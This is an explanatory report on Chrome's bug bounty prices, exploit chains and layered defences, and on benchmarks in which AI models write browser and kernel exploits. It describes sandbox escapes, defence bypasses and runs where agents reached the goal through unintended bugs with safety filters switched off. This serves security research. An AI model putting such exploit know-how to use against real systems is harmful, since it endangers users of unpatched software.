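Google also ended two bonuses introduced in 2025, one for running code in the renderer and one for showing that a bug allowed arbitrary memory reads and writes. But it still offered up to $250,000 for a full chain. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million* reports that the chain has to take over the browser process on the latest operating systems and hardware, and that a chain that also defeats MiraclePtr can earn up to $250,128 more.

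Google gave artificial intelligence as the reason. Researchers could now produce long, detailed write-ups with almost no effort, and Google needed them less because its own tools could explain a bug and suggest a fix. It therefore asked for short reports with a test that proves the bug exists. It also said it was prioritising the kinds of bug that are still difficult for AI tools.

Other programmes had the same problem. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards bugs in widely used open-source software, temporarily stopped taking new reports. In October, Google stopped accepting reports about product vulnerabilities through a separate bounty for open-source code. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs*, writes that automated submissions had risen sharply and that Google considered many of them invalid.

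A low base reward discourages worthless reports, but it also discourages reports of real bugs. On October 13, 2026, Google raised the base from $500 to $2,000. *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the change as a focus on complex memory-safety bugs. Google applied the new rates to any report sent after April 30 that it had not yet assessed.

The table compares the rules at the end of 2024 with the rewards available after October 2026. The October figures for single bugs come from *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026) and *Google передумала экономить на хакерах. Награды за дыры Chrome выросли вчетверо* (Antipov, 2026). Neither Gangwar nor Antipov mentions a change to the full-chain reward or the MiraclePtr bonus, so the last two rows use the April amounts.

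| What the researcher shows | End of 2024 | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic memory bug in the renderer | Up to $7,000 | $2,000 base |
| Memory write in the renderer | Up to $50,000 | Up to $8,000 |
| V8 sandbox bypass | $5,000 or $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Controlled write in the browser process | Up to $90,000 | Up to $20,000 |
| Full chain from a web page | Up to $305,000 | Up to $250,000 |
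| Defeating MiraclePtr | $250,128 extra | Up to $250,128 extra |

The October figure for a controlled write applies only if the researcher triggers it from a web page. Otherwise, the limit is $10,000, according to Antipov.

The headline reward for a full chain stayed at $250,000 in April, and SecurityWeek described the reward as unchanged. But under the 2024 rules, an attack that began on a web page would have earned a renderer reward as well. XBOW's chain began on a web page, and Google paid $250,000 for all three bugs together.

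### What the prices follow

In 2014, Google explained the price as payment for the seller's effort. Few people keep selling at a loss, so if researchers keep bringing Google full chains for $250,000, the chains probably cost them less than that on average, including failed attempts. XBOW estimated its model costs at $40,000, not counting its researchers' time. It also got publicity for a product it sells, so it might have built the chain even for a smaller reward.

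The $250,000 is also uncertain, because Google pays only for the first usable report of a bug. A researcher who sees a one-in-three chance that someone else will report first should value the reward at about $167,000 when deciding whether to start. Researchers whose costs are higher than that stay away, and the price list does not show how many do.

Google says in Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* that rewards depend on the potential security harm of the bug and the quality of the report. The 2026 changes are hard to explain by harm, since a renderer bug could do a Chrome user as much harm in May as in March.

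Google's list can set a low price for a bug that proves very useful to spies. Google paid $55,000 for a V8 bug it fixed in June 2026 but only $1,000 for Gulizia's V8 bug, the first stage of BlueMoon, though attackers exploited both. The $55,000 is exactly the 2024 maximum for a working renderer exploit, so Google probably judged that bug under the old rules. Its finder may also have supplied an exploit when Gulizia did not.

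The growing number of bug reports explains the cut better. Arghire (2026), in *Memory Bugs Account for Most of Chrome's 353 New Security Fixes*, reports that one Chrome release in October fixed 353 flaws, including 163 memory-corruption bugs and 125 use-after-frees. If outsiders had reported all 353, Google would have paid about $2.5 million at the old $7,000 maximum for a basic renderer bug, or about $177,000 at $500 each. Google finds many of the bugs itself without paying anyone, so the real bill is smaller, but the estimate shows why it could not keep paying the old price as reports multiplied.

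Google paid just over $3.7 million for Chrome bugs in 2025, shared among more than 100 researchers, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*. It expected its total spending across all bounties to rise in 2026. The cut therefore looks like the same or a larger budget spread over many more reports, rather than a smaller budget.

Google's rules also tie the reward to how much Google learns from a report. It may pay nothing for a bug it would have fixed anyway, and it pays nothing if its own automated tests find the same bug within 48 hours. As its tools improve, an outsider's report becomes less valuable to Google, even if the bug is just as dangerous and took just as long to find.

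### Prices offered by brokers

Researchers can also sell to brokers, companies that buy exploits and resell them, often to governments. Google concedes in its FAQ that brokers and underground markets may pay more. It does not try to match them, arguing that they are paying for the seller's silence and that the buyer may use the exploit against activists and dissidents. A researcher who reports to Google gets public credit, a quick fix and the freedom to publish. Sharing a bug with a broker normally rules out a reward from Google.

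Some brokers advertise prices, but these are offers, usually maximums, and outsiders rarely learn whether anyone accepted them. A broker might announce a large sum to attract sellers, then pay much less for an exploit that fails often or works on only one version of the browser.

A broker's customer pays to use a bug for as long as it stays secret, whereas Google pays for the chance to fix it. BlueMoon's kernel exploit, for example, seems to have lasted months longer than its V8 exploits, so a spy might pay far more for it even if all three took the same work to build. A high broker price for a chain could therefore mean that it was hard to build, that it was likely to stay secret for a long time, or that a few wealthy customers badly wanted it.

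### Do the prices of the stages add up?

Under its 2024 rules, Google priced a renderer exploit and a sandbox escape separately and paid the sum when one attack did both. This matches Schneier's rule that an attack needing every step costs the sum of its steps, but Google chose to add the rewards and did not learn from watching attackers that their costs add up.

By October 2026, Google was offering up to $8,000 for a renderer write, $5,000 for a V8 sandbox bypass and up to $20,000 for a controlled write in the browser process, or at most $33,000 for all three. It was offering up to $250,000 for a full chain, more than seven times as much.

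The gap opened because Google cut the price of the individual bugs, not because it raised the price of the full chain, so it does not show that layers multiply an attacker's cost. The comparison is also uneven, since a full chain has to be a working exploit, while the $33,000 buys three bugs with less proof. The extra $217,000 pays for writing three reliable exploits as well as for making them work together, and the price list does not separate the two.

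The amounts on the list are also maximums, and a panel at Google decides each reward. The prices support only a narrower conclusion, that in 2026 Google came to value single Chrome bugs much less while still offering roughly as much as before for proof that someone could combine them. This may be because AI tools make bugs easy to find while full chains remain rarer, or because Google wants researchers to spend their time on chains.

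The new prices give researchers a reason to do that. Google now offers up to $20,000 for a sandbox escape that needs no memory corruption, according to Antipov. If Google put Micky's bug in that category today, he could earn more than twelve times as much by finding a renderer exploit to go with it. While he looked for one, the escape would stay unfixed and someone else might find it. Google partly addresses this by letting researchers report a bug immediately and send the working exploit later, normally within six weeks, according to its FAQ.

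## Single bugs that skip a layer

Google's 2024 rules priced a renderer exploit and a sandbox escape separately. Theori, a security company, says in *Cleanly Escaping the Chrome Sandbox*, its account of one such escape, that most attacks need at least one bug for each. That count assumes the attacker goes through the layers in order. But some bugs let an attacker bypass a layer, and others break two at once because both depend on the same software.

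### A kernel feature that Chrome never used

Jann Horn works for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. In June 2025 he was reviewing a new Linux kernel feature when he learned of an obscure older one, MSG_OOB. Programs on the same computer can send each other data through local sockets, and MSG_OOB marks a single byte as urgent so the recipient can read it before the rest. Almost nothing except Oracle's products uses this option on local sockets, but Linux has enabled it by default since 2021 and had no setting to disable it until December 2024.

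Horn found CVE-2025-38236, a use-after-free in the option's code that affected Linux 6.9 and later. To find out how hard it would be to exploit from inside Chrome, he wrote an exploit for Debian Linux that went from native code running in a renderer to control of the kernel (Project Zero, 2025).

Chrome never uses MSG_OOB, but a compromised renderer could, because the renderer sandbox allowed local sockets and did not check which flags a program set when it sent or received data.

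Chrome's developers had tried to prevent this kind of exposure. In a 2012 Chromium Blog post, *A safer playground for your Linux and Chrome OS renderers*, the engineer Julien Tinnes called the kernel a "juicy target" and announced a filter that would block system calls renderers did not need. MSG_OOB got past the filter because it is an option on a call that Chrome allows. Horn lists three earlier cases in which Chrome exposed a rarely used kernel feature in the same way, including a kind of memory used mostly by databases and a type of pipe used only by the kernel's key-storage system. He observes that such side features often seem to have more bugs than the main feature Chrome meant to allow.

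In the usual desktop chain, the attacker goes from the renderer to the browser process, which message checks and MiraclePtr help protect. Horn's exploit skipped the browser process. Once it could rewrite the kernel's memory, it could override the limits on every process, including the browser process. Horn assumed the attacker already had native code running in the renderer, which would still take a V8 bug and a V8 sandbox bypass. That makes three bugs in total, as in the usual chain, but Horn's route gives the attacker control of the whole machine, which would normally take a fourth bug when going through the browser process.

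The sandbox did make Horn's work harder. He couldn't raise the limit on open files or use the two best tools for pausing the kernel partway through copying data. He found a substitute for each among the calls that Chrome still allowed, and the finished exploit used about a dozen kernel features. Security engineers call such restrictions friction, because they slow an attack without blocking it.

One of Linux's defences helped him. Debian's kernel shifts its working memory by a random amount at every system call, so that attackers cannot predict where things will be. Horn could already read kernel memory, so he repeated the call until the shift put his target where he needed it. Without the random shifts, some of those memory locations could never have lined up. Horn reported this to the kernel's security developers in *abusing CONFIG_RANDOMIZE_KSTACK_OFFSET to assist with exploitation* (2025)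 on the day he published. The defence works against an attacker who has only one try or cannot see the result, and Horn had neither limitation.

### Why the kernel's testers missed it

The bug dates from mid-2024, when Linux developers fixed an inconsistency in how the option behaved and introduced two closely related memory bugs in the process. Google's automated tester, which runs semi-random sequences of system calls, found one of them that August. The developers fixed it, but a program could still violate an assumption in the new code with a slightly longer sequence of calls. Horn found the remaining bug by reading the code.

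Triggering the bug that the tester found takes six system calls in the right order, while triggering Horn's takes eight. The chance that a random tester picks the right order falls exponentially with the number of calls. If the tester had a 1-in-50 chance of choosing each call correctly, two more calls would make the bug 2,500 times harder to hit. Defenders hope that adding layers will multiply difficulty in this way, but here it hid the bug from the people trying to fix it. Someone reading the code does not face the same difficulty, because they do not have to guess the calls.

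Linux's developers fixed the bug, and Chrome's developers blocked renderers from sending MSG_OOB messages. Chrome's change protects people whose kernel is out of date and should protect against many future bugs in the same feature.

### One kernel or processor under two layers

Chromium's *Linux Sandboxing* describes several layers. One gives a renderer an almost empty view of the system. Another, which the document calls a "layer-2 sandbox", filters the renderer's system calls to shelter the kernel from malicious code. The kernel enforces both layers, so an attacker who controls it has defeated both. The filter still helps because it reduces the number of kernel bugs a renderer can reach.

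Android gives a clearer example of a shared kernel. To take over a phone, an attacker in a renderer normally has to escape the renderer sandbox and then the app sandbox around Chrome. Both barriers rely on Binder, the part of Android's kernel that passes messages between processes. In a summary on sec.today, *Exploiting CVE-2020-0041*, researchers describe a Binder bug they reported to Google in December 2019. They used it in one exploit to go from a renderer to the browser process, and in another to go from an ordinary app to full control of the phone.

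Despite this common-cause failure, the second layer still added work, because the researchers had to write two exploits. But they had to find only one vulnerability, and one bug rather than two would have had to stay secret for the chain to last. Google's March 2020 security update covered the bug, so it should have stopped both exploits.

The shared part can also be the hardware. RIDL, a flaw in Intel processors, lets one program read fragments of data that another is handling. Chrome's message system, Mojo, uses secret values to route messages. Röttger (2020) showed that a renderer could use RIDL to learn these values and then send messages to privileged parts of Chrome. On Windows, he read files and ran a script outside the sandbox. The attack could work even if Chrome's code had no memory bugs, because the leak came from the processor that the processes shared.

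### A drawing permission that also allowed typing

Some cases of sharing don't involve a bug in the shared part. On a Mac, the WindowServer program draws every application's windows, so Chrome's GPU process must be able to contact it. Apple's Mac sandbox uses a list of the services a process may contact, and Chrome's developers put WindowServer on the GPU process's list.

PWNAI's *CVE-2026-106378* explains that the list controls which services the process can reach but not what it asks them to do. WindowServer handles drawing but also accepts simulated keystrokes. PWNAI, which sells automated security testing, showed that code in the GPU process could use its connection to WindowServer to type on the user's desktop. The demonstration opened the Mac's search box, typed the name of the calculator and pressed Return.

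The sandbox still stopped the GPU process from starting a program directly, and PWNAI's attempt to do so failed. The calculator opened because macOS treated the keystrokes as if the user had typed them, and it ran as an ordinary program outside the sandbox. An attacker could have opened a terminal and typed commands instead. Security engineers call a program in WindowServer's position a confused deputy because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who should not have it. The ForumTroll exploit used the browser process in a similar way.

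PWNAI's title calls this a route to running code on the computer, but the attacker needs two things first:

- **Control of the GPU process.** PWNAI did not attack it. The company built its own copy of Chromium and ran its test code inside the process after the sandbox was on.
- **A Mac permission called Accessibility.** People grant it to programs that control the computer for them. In the test, PWNAI launched Chrome directly from the Mac's terminal program, and the GPU process inherited the permission from the program that launched it.

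PWNAI states that sandboxed apps usually have this permission or can ask for it. That seems too broad for Chrome. Few people start a browser from a terminal, and those who open Chrome normally would probably be at risk only if they had given Chrome itself the permission.

An attacker can need several bugs to take control of the GPU process. Calif's chain used five to get there from V8, and it ran on Windows, so an attacker could not simply have added the Mac bug to the end. But an attacker doesn't have to start in V8. Zheng and colleagues point out that when a computer uses its graphics hardware to play video, Chrome unpacks the file in the renderer but decodes the video in the GPU process. A bug in that decoding, or in the code that handles a page's shaders, could put an attacker in the GPU process without a V8 bug, a V8 sandbox bypass or control of a renderer. The graphics component is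 also the largest part of the browser, at about 33 million lines by the survey's count, which gives attackers a lot of code to search for such a bug.

Google released the fix in Chrome 155 on October 6, 2026. The GPU process now gives up any permission it would have inherited from the program that launched Chrome. It can still contact WindowServer, because it needs to draw.

A web page can also disrupt WindowServer without taking control of any process. auberon.xyz's *The Deathray* (2026) describes a page that freezes a Mac's screen when someone clicks a link in Chrome, Firefox or Safari. The page gives the graphics chip a task that never finishes, and WindowServer has to wait because it uses the same chip. If it waits long enough, macOS restarts the computer. The attacker cannot read any data this way. On the other operating systems the page's creator tried, only the browser tab froze, and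 the computer ran slowly until the user closed the tab. The browser's process boundaries are the same on a Mac as elsewhere, so the difference comes from how macOS shares the chip.

### V8 bugs that return after a fix

Bugs in V8 do not normally skip a layer, because most chains begin there. But a fix for one of them often leaves in place the weakness that made it useful to attackers. In *When Flaws Cascade*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 241 serious vulnerabilities from 2017 to 2024 in four JavaScript engines. Of these, 93 were in V8 and the rest were in the engines of Safari, Firefox and an older version of Microsoft Edge.

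The researchers ran published exploits or demonstrations for 75 of the vulnerabilities and traced each error through the engine. In 32 cases the error corrupted memory directly. In the other 43, a small error passed through several stages of the engine before it did any damage. The researchers sorted these into 22 patterns, which they call trigger chains. A trigger chain happens entirely inside the engine, so it is only the beginning of an exploit chain.

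In 30 of the 43 cases, the compiler removed a safety check that it wrongly treated as unnecessary. For example, a compiler may estimate the range of values a number can take. If, by that estimate, a position in a list can never go past the end, the compiler drops the check to save time. An error in the estimate is harmless on its own, but once the check is gone, a script can read or write outside the list.

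Developers had fixed the original mistake in all 43 cases. Ma and colleagues use V8 to show why that was not enough:

| Date | What happened in V8 |
|---|---|
| November 2018 | Developers fixed a wrong range estimate that had led the compiler to remove a check |
| After that fix | Similar bugs appeared and followed the same path through the compiler |
| February 2019 | Developers hardened the step that removes checks, which blocked the path for the whole family |
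| November 2019 | A new bug used a wrong range estimate to miscalculate the length of a list, which avoided the hardened step |

The hardening did more than the individual fixes, but attackers found a way around it within ten months. The study traces this sequence for one family of bugs and does not measure how often bug families return in general. The researchers also traced only the 75 bugs with a public exploit or demonstration, so the 22 patterns may not hold for the other 166.

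A family of bugs makes it easier for an attacker to replace a broken stage. Someone who has worked out how to turn a wrong estimate into control of memory can keep that part of the exploit and look for another wrong estimate. The V8 sandbox addresses the problem more broadly, because its designers assumed that attackers would keep finding bugs like these.

### Old copies of Chromium inside other programs

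Many desktop applications are web pages in their own window. Their makers build them with Electron, a toolkit that packages a copy of Chromium with each application. When Google fixes a bug in Chrome, the application stays vulnerable until its maker releases an update with the fix.

In April 2026, when the newest version of Chrome was 147, a researcher at the security company Hacktron checked the applications on his own computer. Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026) lists what he found.

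| Application | Chromium version | Versions behind Chrome | Renderer sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 132 | 15 | On |
| Discord | 138 | 9 | Off for the main window |
| Cursor | 142 | 5 | On |
| Notion | 144 | 3 | On |
| Claude Desktop | 146 | 1 | On |

Chrome was releasing a new version about every four weeks, so Slack's copy was more than a year old and Discord's about eight months. These figures come from one person's computer, and an old version can be safer than its number suggests if the application's maker has copied individual fixes into it. But Hacktron writes that all five copies had unpatched, publicly known sandbox escapes.

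Discord's main window had no renderer sandbox, so an attacker needed only a V8 bug and a V8 sandbox bypass, while the other four applications required three bugs. Counting Chrome's defences would have overstated the number of bugs needed to exploit Discord, even though both programs use the same engine.

The other four applications had every layer, but in old versions. An attacker who targets an up-to-date browser has to find an unfixed bug in each layer. An old copy still contains the bugs fixed since its release, in every layer, and the public fixes show an attacker where to look. Google says Chrome 155 alone contained 247 security fixes. Some would not matter to an application that uses only part of Chromium, but a single missed update can still weaken every layer at once.

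Applications do have one advantage over browsers. An attacker can cheaply get someone to open a hostile page in a browser, whereas Discord's window normally shows only Discord's own pages. Hacktron notes that the attacker would first have to find a flaw in discord.com that let them run a script there. The full attack therefore needs two bugs in Chromium and one in the website, although the website bug may be much easier to find than a sandbox escape.

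### Independent on which route?

The number of bugs counted in these cases depends on where the attacker starts, which official descriptions of Chrome's vulnerabilities often state. NVD's *CVE-2026-9906 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in Chrome's graphics code for an attacker "who had compromised the renderer process". INCIBE's *CVE-2026-6314* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the same kind of flaw in the same component, but this attacker must already have compromised the GPU process. Chrome's developers rated both as high severity. An attacker who controls only a renderer could try the first flaw immediately but would need another bug before using the second.

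Two layers can therefore be independent on one route and fail together on another. On Android, an attacker who escapes the renderer sandbox through a bug in Chrome's message system still has to escape the app sandbox, but an attacker with the Binder bug can use it to get past both. Anyone who says that two layers are independent has to specify the attacker's starting point, target and route.

Layers usually stop being independent because they share a kernel, a permission or code. If the same kernel enforces two barriers, one kernel bug can break both. A permission granted for one purpose may also allow something else, as it did with WindowServer. Different products can share code, as applications that carry an old Chromium do, and a whole family of bugs can depend on the same compiler step.

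A made-up example shows how much a shared kernel can matter. Suppose that in a given month an attacker has independent 10% chances of holding a working exploit for each of two barriers, so the chance of having both is 1%. If the attacker also has a 2% chance of holding a kernel bug that defeats both barriers, the chance of getting through rises to about 3%. Halving the chance of an exploit for each barrier lowers the total only to about 2.2%, while halving the chance of the kernel bug alone lowers it to about 2%.

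Chrome's developers did this when they blocked MSG_OOB, which no web page needed. They can do less about the connection to WindowServer, because Chrome needs it to draw on a Mac's screen.

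## AI models as exploit writers

Many defences against exploits work by taking up skilled people's time. A layer that adds three weeks of tedious work deters many attackers because few people can do that work, and they charge a lot for it. AI models can now do much of it for thousands of dollars or less, as XBOW's six-day chain suggests, and Google has already cut what it pays for single Chrome bugs. Layers that mainly take up time therefore protect less than they used to. Tests published since April 2026 give some idea of which layers still stop an attacker whose labour is cheap.

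### The Firefox test

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected companies and software developers because of its skill at hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, on bugs in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 had found the bugs in Firefox 147, and Mozilla fixed them in the next version.

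Anthropic had spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to turn those bugs into exploits with Opus 4.6, and two attempts worked. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In 29 more attempts it gained control of a processor register, a step towards running code. Tom's Hardware gives the rates as 72.4% and 11.6%, which is consistent with 250 attempts in total. These rates are per attempt, so the 181 successes may include many exploits for the same bug.

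According to a footnote, the test program imitated the process in which Firefox handles web pages, "without the browser's process sandbox or other defense-in-depth mitigations". The 181 exploits therefore got through one layer, and an attacker who used one against a real copy of Firefox would still have faced the others. The test shows that a model had made the renderer stage much cheaper, but it did not measure the cost of the remaining stages.

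Mythos Preview went further the same month, finding new bugs in every major browser. One of its exploits chained four of them to escape both the renderer sandbox and the operating system's. People helped with at least some of this work. In one case, Anthropic's researchers worked with the model to extend an exploit it had built alone, adding a sandbox escape and a kernel exploit so that a web page could write to the operating system's kernel. Because the bugs were still unfixed, Anthropic published only cryptographic fingerprints of the exploits, which will let outsiders check later that Anthropic had them.

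### Linux, from inside and over the network

Linux randomises its kernel's addresses too, so someone who can overwrite kernel memory usually needs another bug that leaks an address. Carlini and colleagues have nearly a dozen examples in which Mythos Preview joined two, three or sometimes four bugs in this way. Each began with an ordinary user's access to the machine and ended with complete control of it.

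The researchers also gave the model a list of 100 known memory bugs in the Linux kernel. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half. They describe two of these exploits in detail. One cost less than $1,000 and the other less than $2,000, and each took under a day. Both need a network-administration permission that most hardened machines deny.

The more expensive exploit started from a bug in MSG_OOB, the obscure socket option that Horn also exploited. The bug leaked one byte of kernel memory at a time. Linux has a check that kills any process trying to copy data out of the parts of the kernel an attacker most wants to read, and a person might have given up on the bug there. The model found the data it needed in places the check doesn't cover.

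Many of the Linux bugs that Mythos Preview found could be triggered remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not produced a working remote exploit. Carlini and colleagues credit the kernel's defence in depth without saying which defences were responsible. Largely the same defences did not stop local attacks, and part of the difference is probably that a remote attacker can't run a program on the target, which leaves fewer ways to arrange its memory or read a leaked address.

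That had changed by October, when a newer Anthropic model had built an exploit that takes full control of a Linux server over the network without logging in, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026). The exploit works only on servers that accept multipath TCP, a way of splitting one connection over several network routes. Linux's developers released a fix on October 15. The April failure therefore reflected the limits of one model as well as the strength of the defences.

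### A path with no defences on it

FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers, shows that some of a system's layers of defence can do nothing to stop a particular route of attack. The part of its kernel that shares files over a network had a 17-year-old flaw that let it copy up to 400 bytes from an incoming message into a space with room for 96. Anyone on the internet who could reach the file-sharing service could use the flaw to take over the machine without an account. Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote the exploit after several hours of scanning, with no human help beyond the initial request.

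FreeBSD defends against this kind of overflow with a stack canary, a secret value placed after the buffer. An overflow changes the value, and the kernel detects the change before the attacker gains control. But FreeBSD's compiler setting adds canaries only to functions that contain arrays of characters, and the programmer had declared this buffer as an array of integers. FreeBSD doesn't randomise the kernel's address either, so the attacker didn't need to leak it. The only obstacle left was an identifier with about four billion possible values, and the server disclosed most of the information needed to work it out.

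Carlini and colleagues write that, from reading the code, they might have assumed the canary made the bug harmless. They learned that it didn't because the model tried to exploit the bug. A defender relying on a list of FreeBSD's protections would have made the same mistake, because the list includes canaries. The easiest way to find out whether a layer covers a given path may now be to ask a model to attack that path.

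Opus 4.6 had also exploited this bug, with a person guiding it. The defences on the harder Linux targets made more difference to the older model, which usually failed to write exploits by itself.

### Friction and hard barriers

Based on these results, Carlini and colleagues distinguish friction, which only slows an attack, from hard barriers, which block it until the attacker finds another flaw. They expect friction to weaken considerably, because many copies of a model can do tedious work quickly. Their two examples of hard barriers are the random placement of the kernel in memory and W^X, a rule that prevents a program from being able to both change and run the contents of a piece of memory at the same time.

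Cheap labour affects the two kinds of layer differently. Suppose a layer adds 200 hours of work for an expert who charges $200 an hour, or $40,000 in total. If a model does the same work for $1,000, the layer has lost almost all its value. A hard barrier also becomes cheaper to get past, because models search for bugs too, but the cost still depends on how many suitable bugs there are. If finding each bug is a matter of luck, finding one takes five times as long when two are left as when there were ten, and no budget is enough when none are left.

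The Linux results mostly fit this account. The check on copying kernel memory was friction, since the model got around it with more steps and no extra bug. Random placement of the kernel was a hard barrier, because the local chains usually used a whole bug to defeat it. That bug did not have to be a memory error. In one case, the kernel deliberately gave a program a kernel address, and the model noticed that this revealed where the kernel was.

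W^X would have added friction to the FreeBSD exploit but not stopped it. The exploit never needed to run new code, because it strung together fragments of code that were already in the kernel. This technique is old, and against an attacker who knows it, W^X only adds the work of finding useful fragments and fitting them into the available space. In this case the fragments did not fit, so the model split the attack across six messages.

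A layer can therefore be friction or a hard barrier, depending on the attack route and what the attacker already knows. A public workaround turns a hard barrier into friction for anyone who reads about the workaround, unless the software's maker can remove it.

### ExploitGym: the same bugs with defences on and off

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how much a layer of defence adds to an attacker's work. It contains 898 tasks built from real bugs that developers have since fixed. In each task, an AI agent gets the program's source code, a description of the bug and an input that triggers it. The agent has two hours to write an exploit that runs code with privileges it should not have, and must fetch a secret value to prove that the exploit works. A second model checks that the agent used the intended bug.

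| Target | Tasks | Defences the researchers could switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs and libraries, such as FFmpeg and OpenSSL | 520 | Address randomisation, stack canaries |
| V8, running outside the browser | 185 | Address randomisation, the V8 sandbox |
| Linux kernel | 193 | Random placement of the kernel, limits on user namespaces |

User namespaces let an ordinary program act as an administrator inside a private area, which exposes more of the kernel's code to attack.

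Wang and colleagues ran seven models with the defences off, then ran each model again on the tasks it had solved, this time with the defences on. The table below shows how many exploits each model produced without the defences (before the arrow) and how many it could still produce with them (after the arrow).

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | All 898 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
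| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 7 → 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 0 |

The defences lowered Mythos Preview's success rate from 17% to 5% of all tasks, and GPT-5.5's from 13% to 2%. They stopped the four weakest models completely. On V8, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 21% to 9%.

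These figures show one way a layer can multiply an attacker's cost. An attacker who needs a V8 exploit has to keep trying bugs until one works, and the failed attempts add to the cost. For Mythos Preview, about one V8 bug in five led to a working exploit without the defences and about one in eleven with them, so the defences roughly doubled the expected number of bugs it had to try. For GPT-5.5, they raised that number from about seven to about 60. The multiplier shrinks as the attacker gets better, and it applies to a single stage. The costs of separate stages still add up.

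The cost in dollars is still small even after the defences multiply it. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task on average, or roughly $31,000 for the whole benchmark. That is about $260 for each of its 120 exploits. Counting only the 21 that survived the defences, it is about $1,500 each, plus whatever the second run cost.

There are several reasons to be careful with these numbers as the price of a layer:

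- **The defences came back together.** The published results don't show how many V8 exploits the V8 sandbox stopped and how many address randomisation did.
- **Other layers were missing.** V8 ran as a separate program, without the renderer sandbox, so none of the 17 surviving exploits would have been a full chain.
- **The bugs were known.** The agents did not have to find them, and some escaped the V8 sandbox by methods that other people had already published.
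- **Two hours was short for the best model.** When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours with the defences off, Opus 4.6 stopped making progress within 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving tasks well after the second hour.

Some agents reached the secret value through a bug other than the one they had been given. With the defences off, GPT-5.5 did so 90 times and Mythos Preview 69 times. Usually the agent found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the intended one. The table doesn't count these runs as successes, but a real attacker could use any bug that worked. The runs also suggest that an agent can quickly find a replacement for a bug that has been fixed, at least in older versions of the software.

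Wang and colleagues ran the models with their makers' safety filters off. When they turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked every attempt, 88% of them before the agent had done anything. The prompts did not disguise the request, so this measures how the filters respond to people who ask openly.

### Where the models stop

*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes another benchmark, ExploitBench, which shows how far a model gets before it fails. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 patched V8 bugs. It divides the work of writing an exploit into 16 steps, from triggering the bug to running any code the attacker chooses in V8's process, and a program checks each step.

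Every model tested could trigger the bugs. Models from Opus 4.6 onwards could also corrupt memory inside the V8 sandbox, but most got no further. Only Mythos Preview escaped the sandbox reliably, and it reached the last step on 21 of the 41 bugs. No other model reached that step in the standard test, though one did on two bugs with its own specialised tooling.

Those two benchmarks make the V8 sandbox look stronger than it did in 2024, when Google called it a "beta". In May 2026 the sandbox stopped nearly every model that could already control the memory inside it. But the best model escaped on half the bugs, and by August XBOW had escaped the sandbox using a model that anyone could pay to use.

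Mythos Preview's exploits could also be more reliable than the public ones. For one bug, earlier exploits worked only some of the time, and the model wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had once discussed the same approach and rejected it as too complex. In a three-stage chain, raising each stage's success rate from 80% to 98% would raise the whole chain's from about 51% to 94%.

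### From a public fix to an exploit

BlueMoon's developer seems to have worked from a public fix and had at most 21 days to write an exploit. Turning a public fix into an exploit takes time, but this only slows an attacker, because the fix already shows where the bug is.

For *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos Preview 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine. The model wrote its first working exploit in just under an hour and had eight after about 12 hours. These fixes took a median of 19 days to reach users after appearing in Mozilla's public code. As in the April test, the exploits attacked only the engine, so each would still have needed a sandbox escape.

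The team then tested the model on 21 fixes for the Windows kernel, where it had only compiled files to compare. It wrote eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control, at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 bugs as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 13 of those, and took control of the machine with one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely".

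BlueMoon used a kernel exploit of this kind for its last stage. An exploit built from a public fix works only on computers that haven't installed the update, but there are many of those. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for businesses, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices. Xiao and colleagues conclude that software makers should release fixes faster, but they think that moving to safer programming languages to reduce the number of bugs, or adding defences that end a whole class of exploit, would be more durable. Their examples include hardware shadow stacks, which keep a protected second copy of the addresses a program should return to and would catch attacks that string together existing code.

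### The Chrome and Safari chains of October 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks built over several months with an unreleased model. One is the Linux attack already described, and the others targeted Chrome, Safari, locked Android phones and Windows servers. Anthropic ran them in its own laboratory and reported the bugs to the software makers before publishing.

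The Chrome attack opened the calculator on an ordinary Mac within seconds of a page loading. According to The Hacker News, it used four bugs:

| Where the bug was | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|
| V8 | Corrupted memory in the JavaScript engine |
| V8 sandbox | Control of the renderer process |
| CacheStorage, which stores files for websites | The layout of the browser process's memory |
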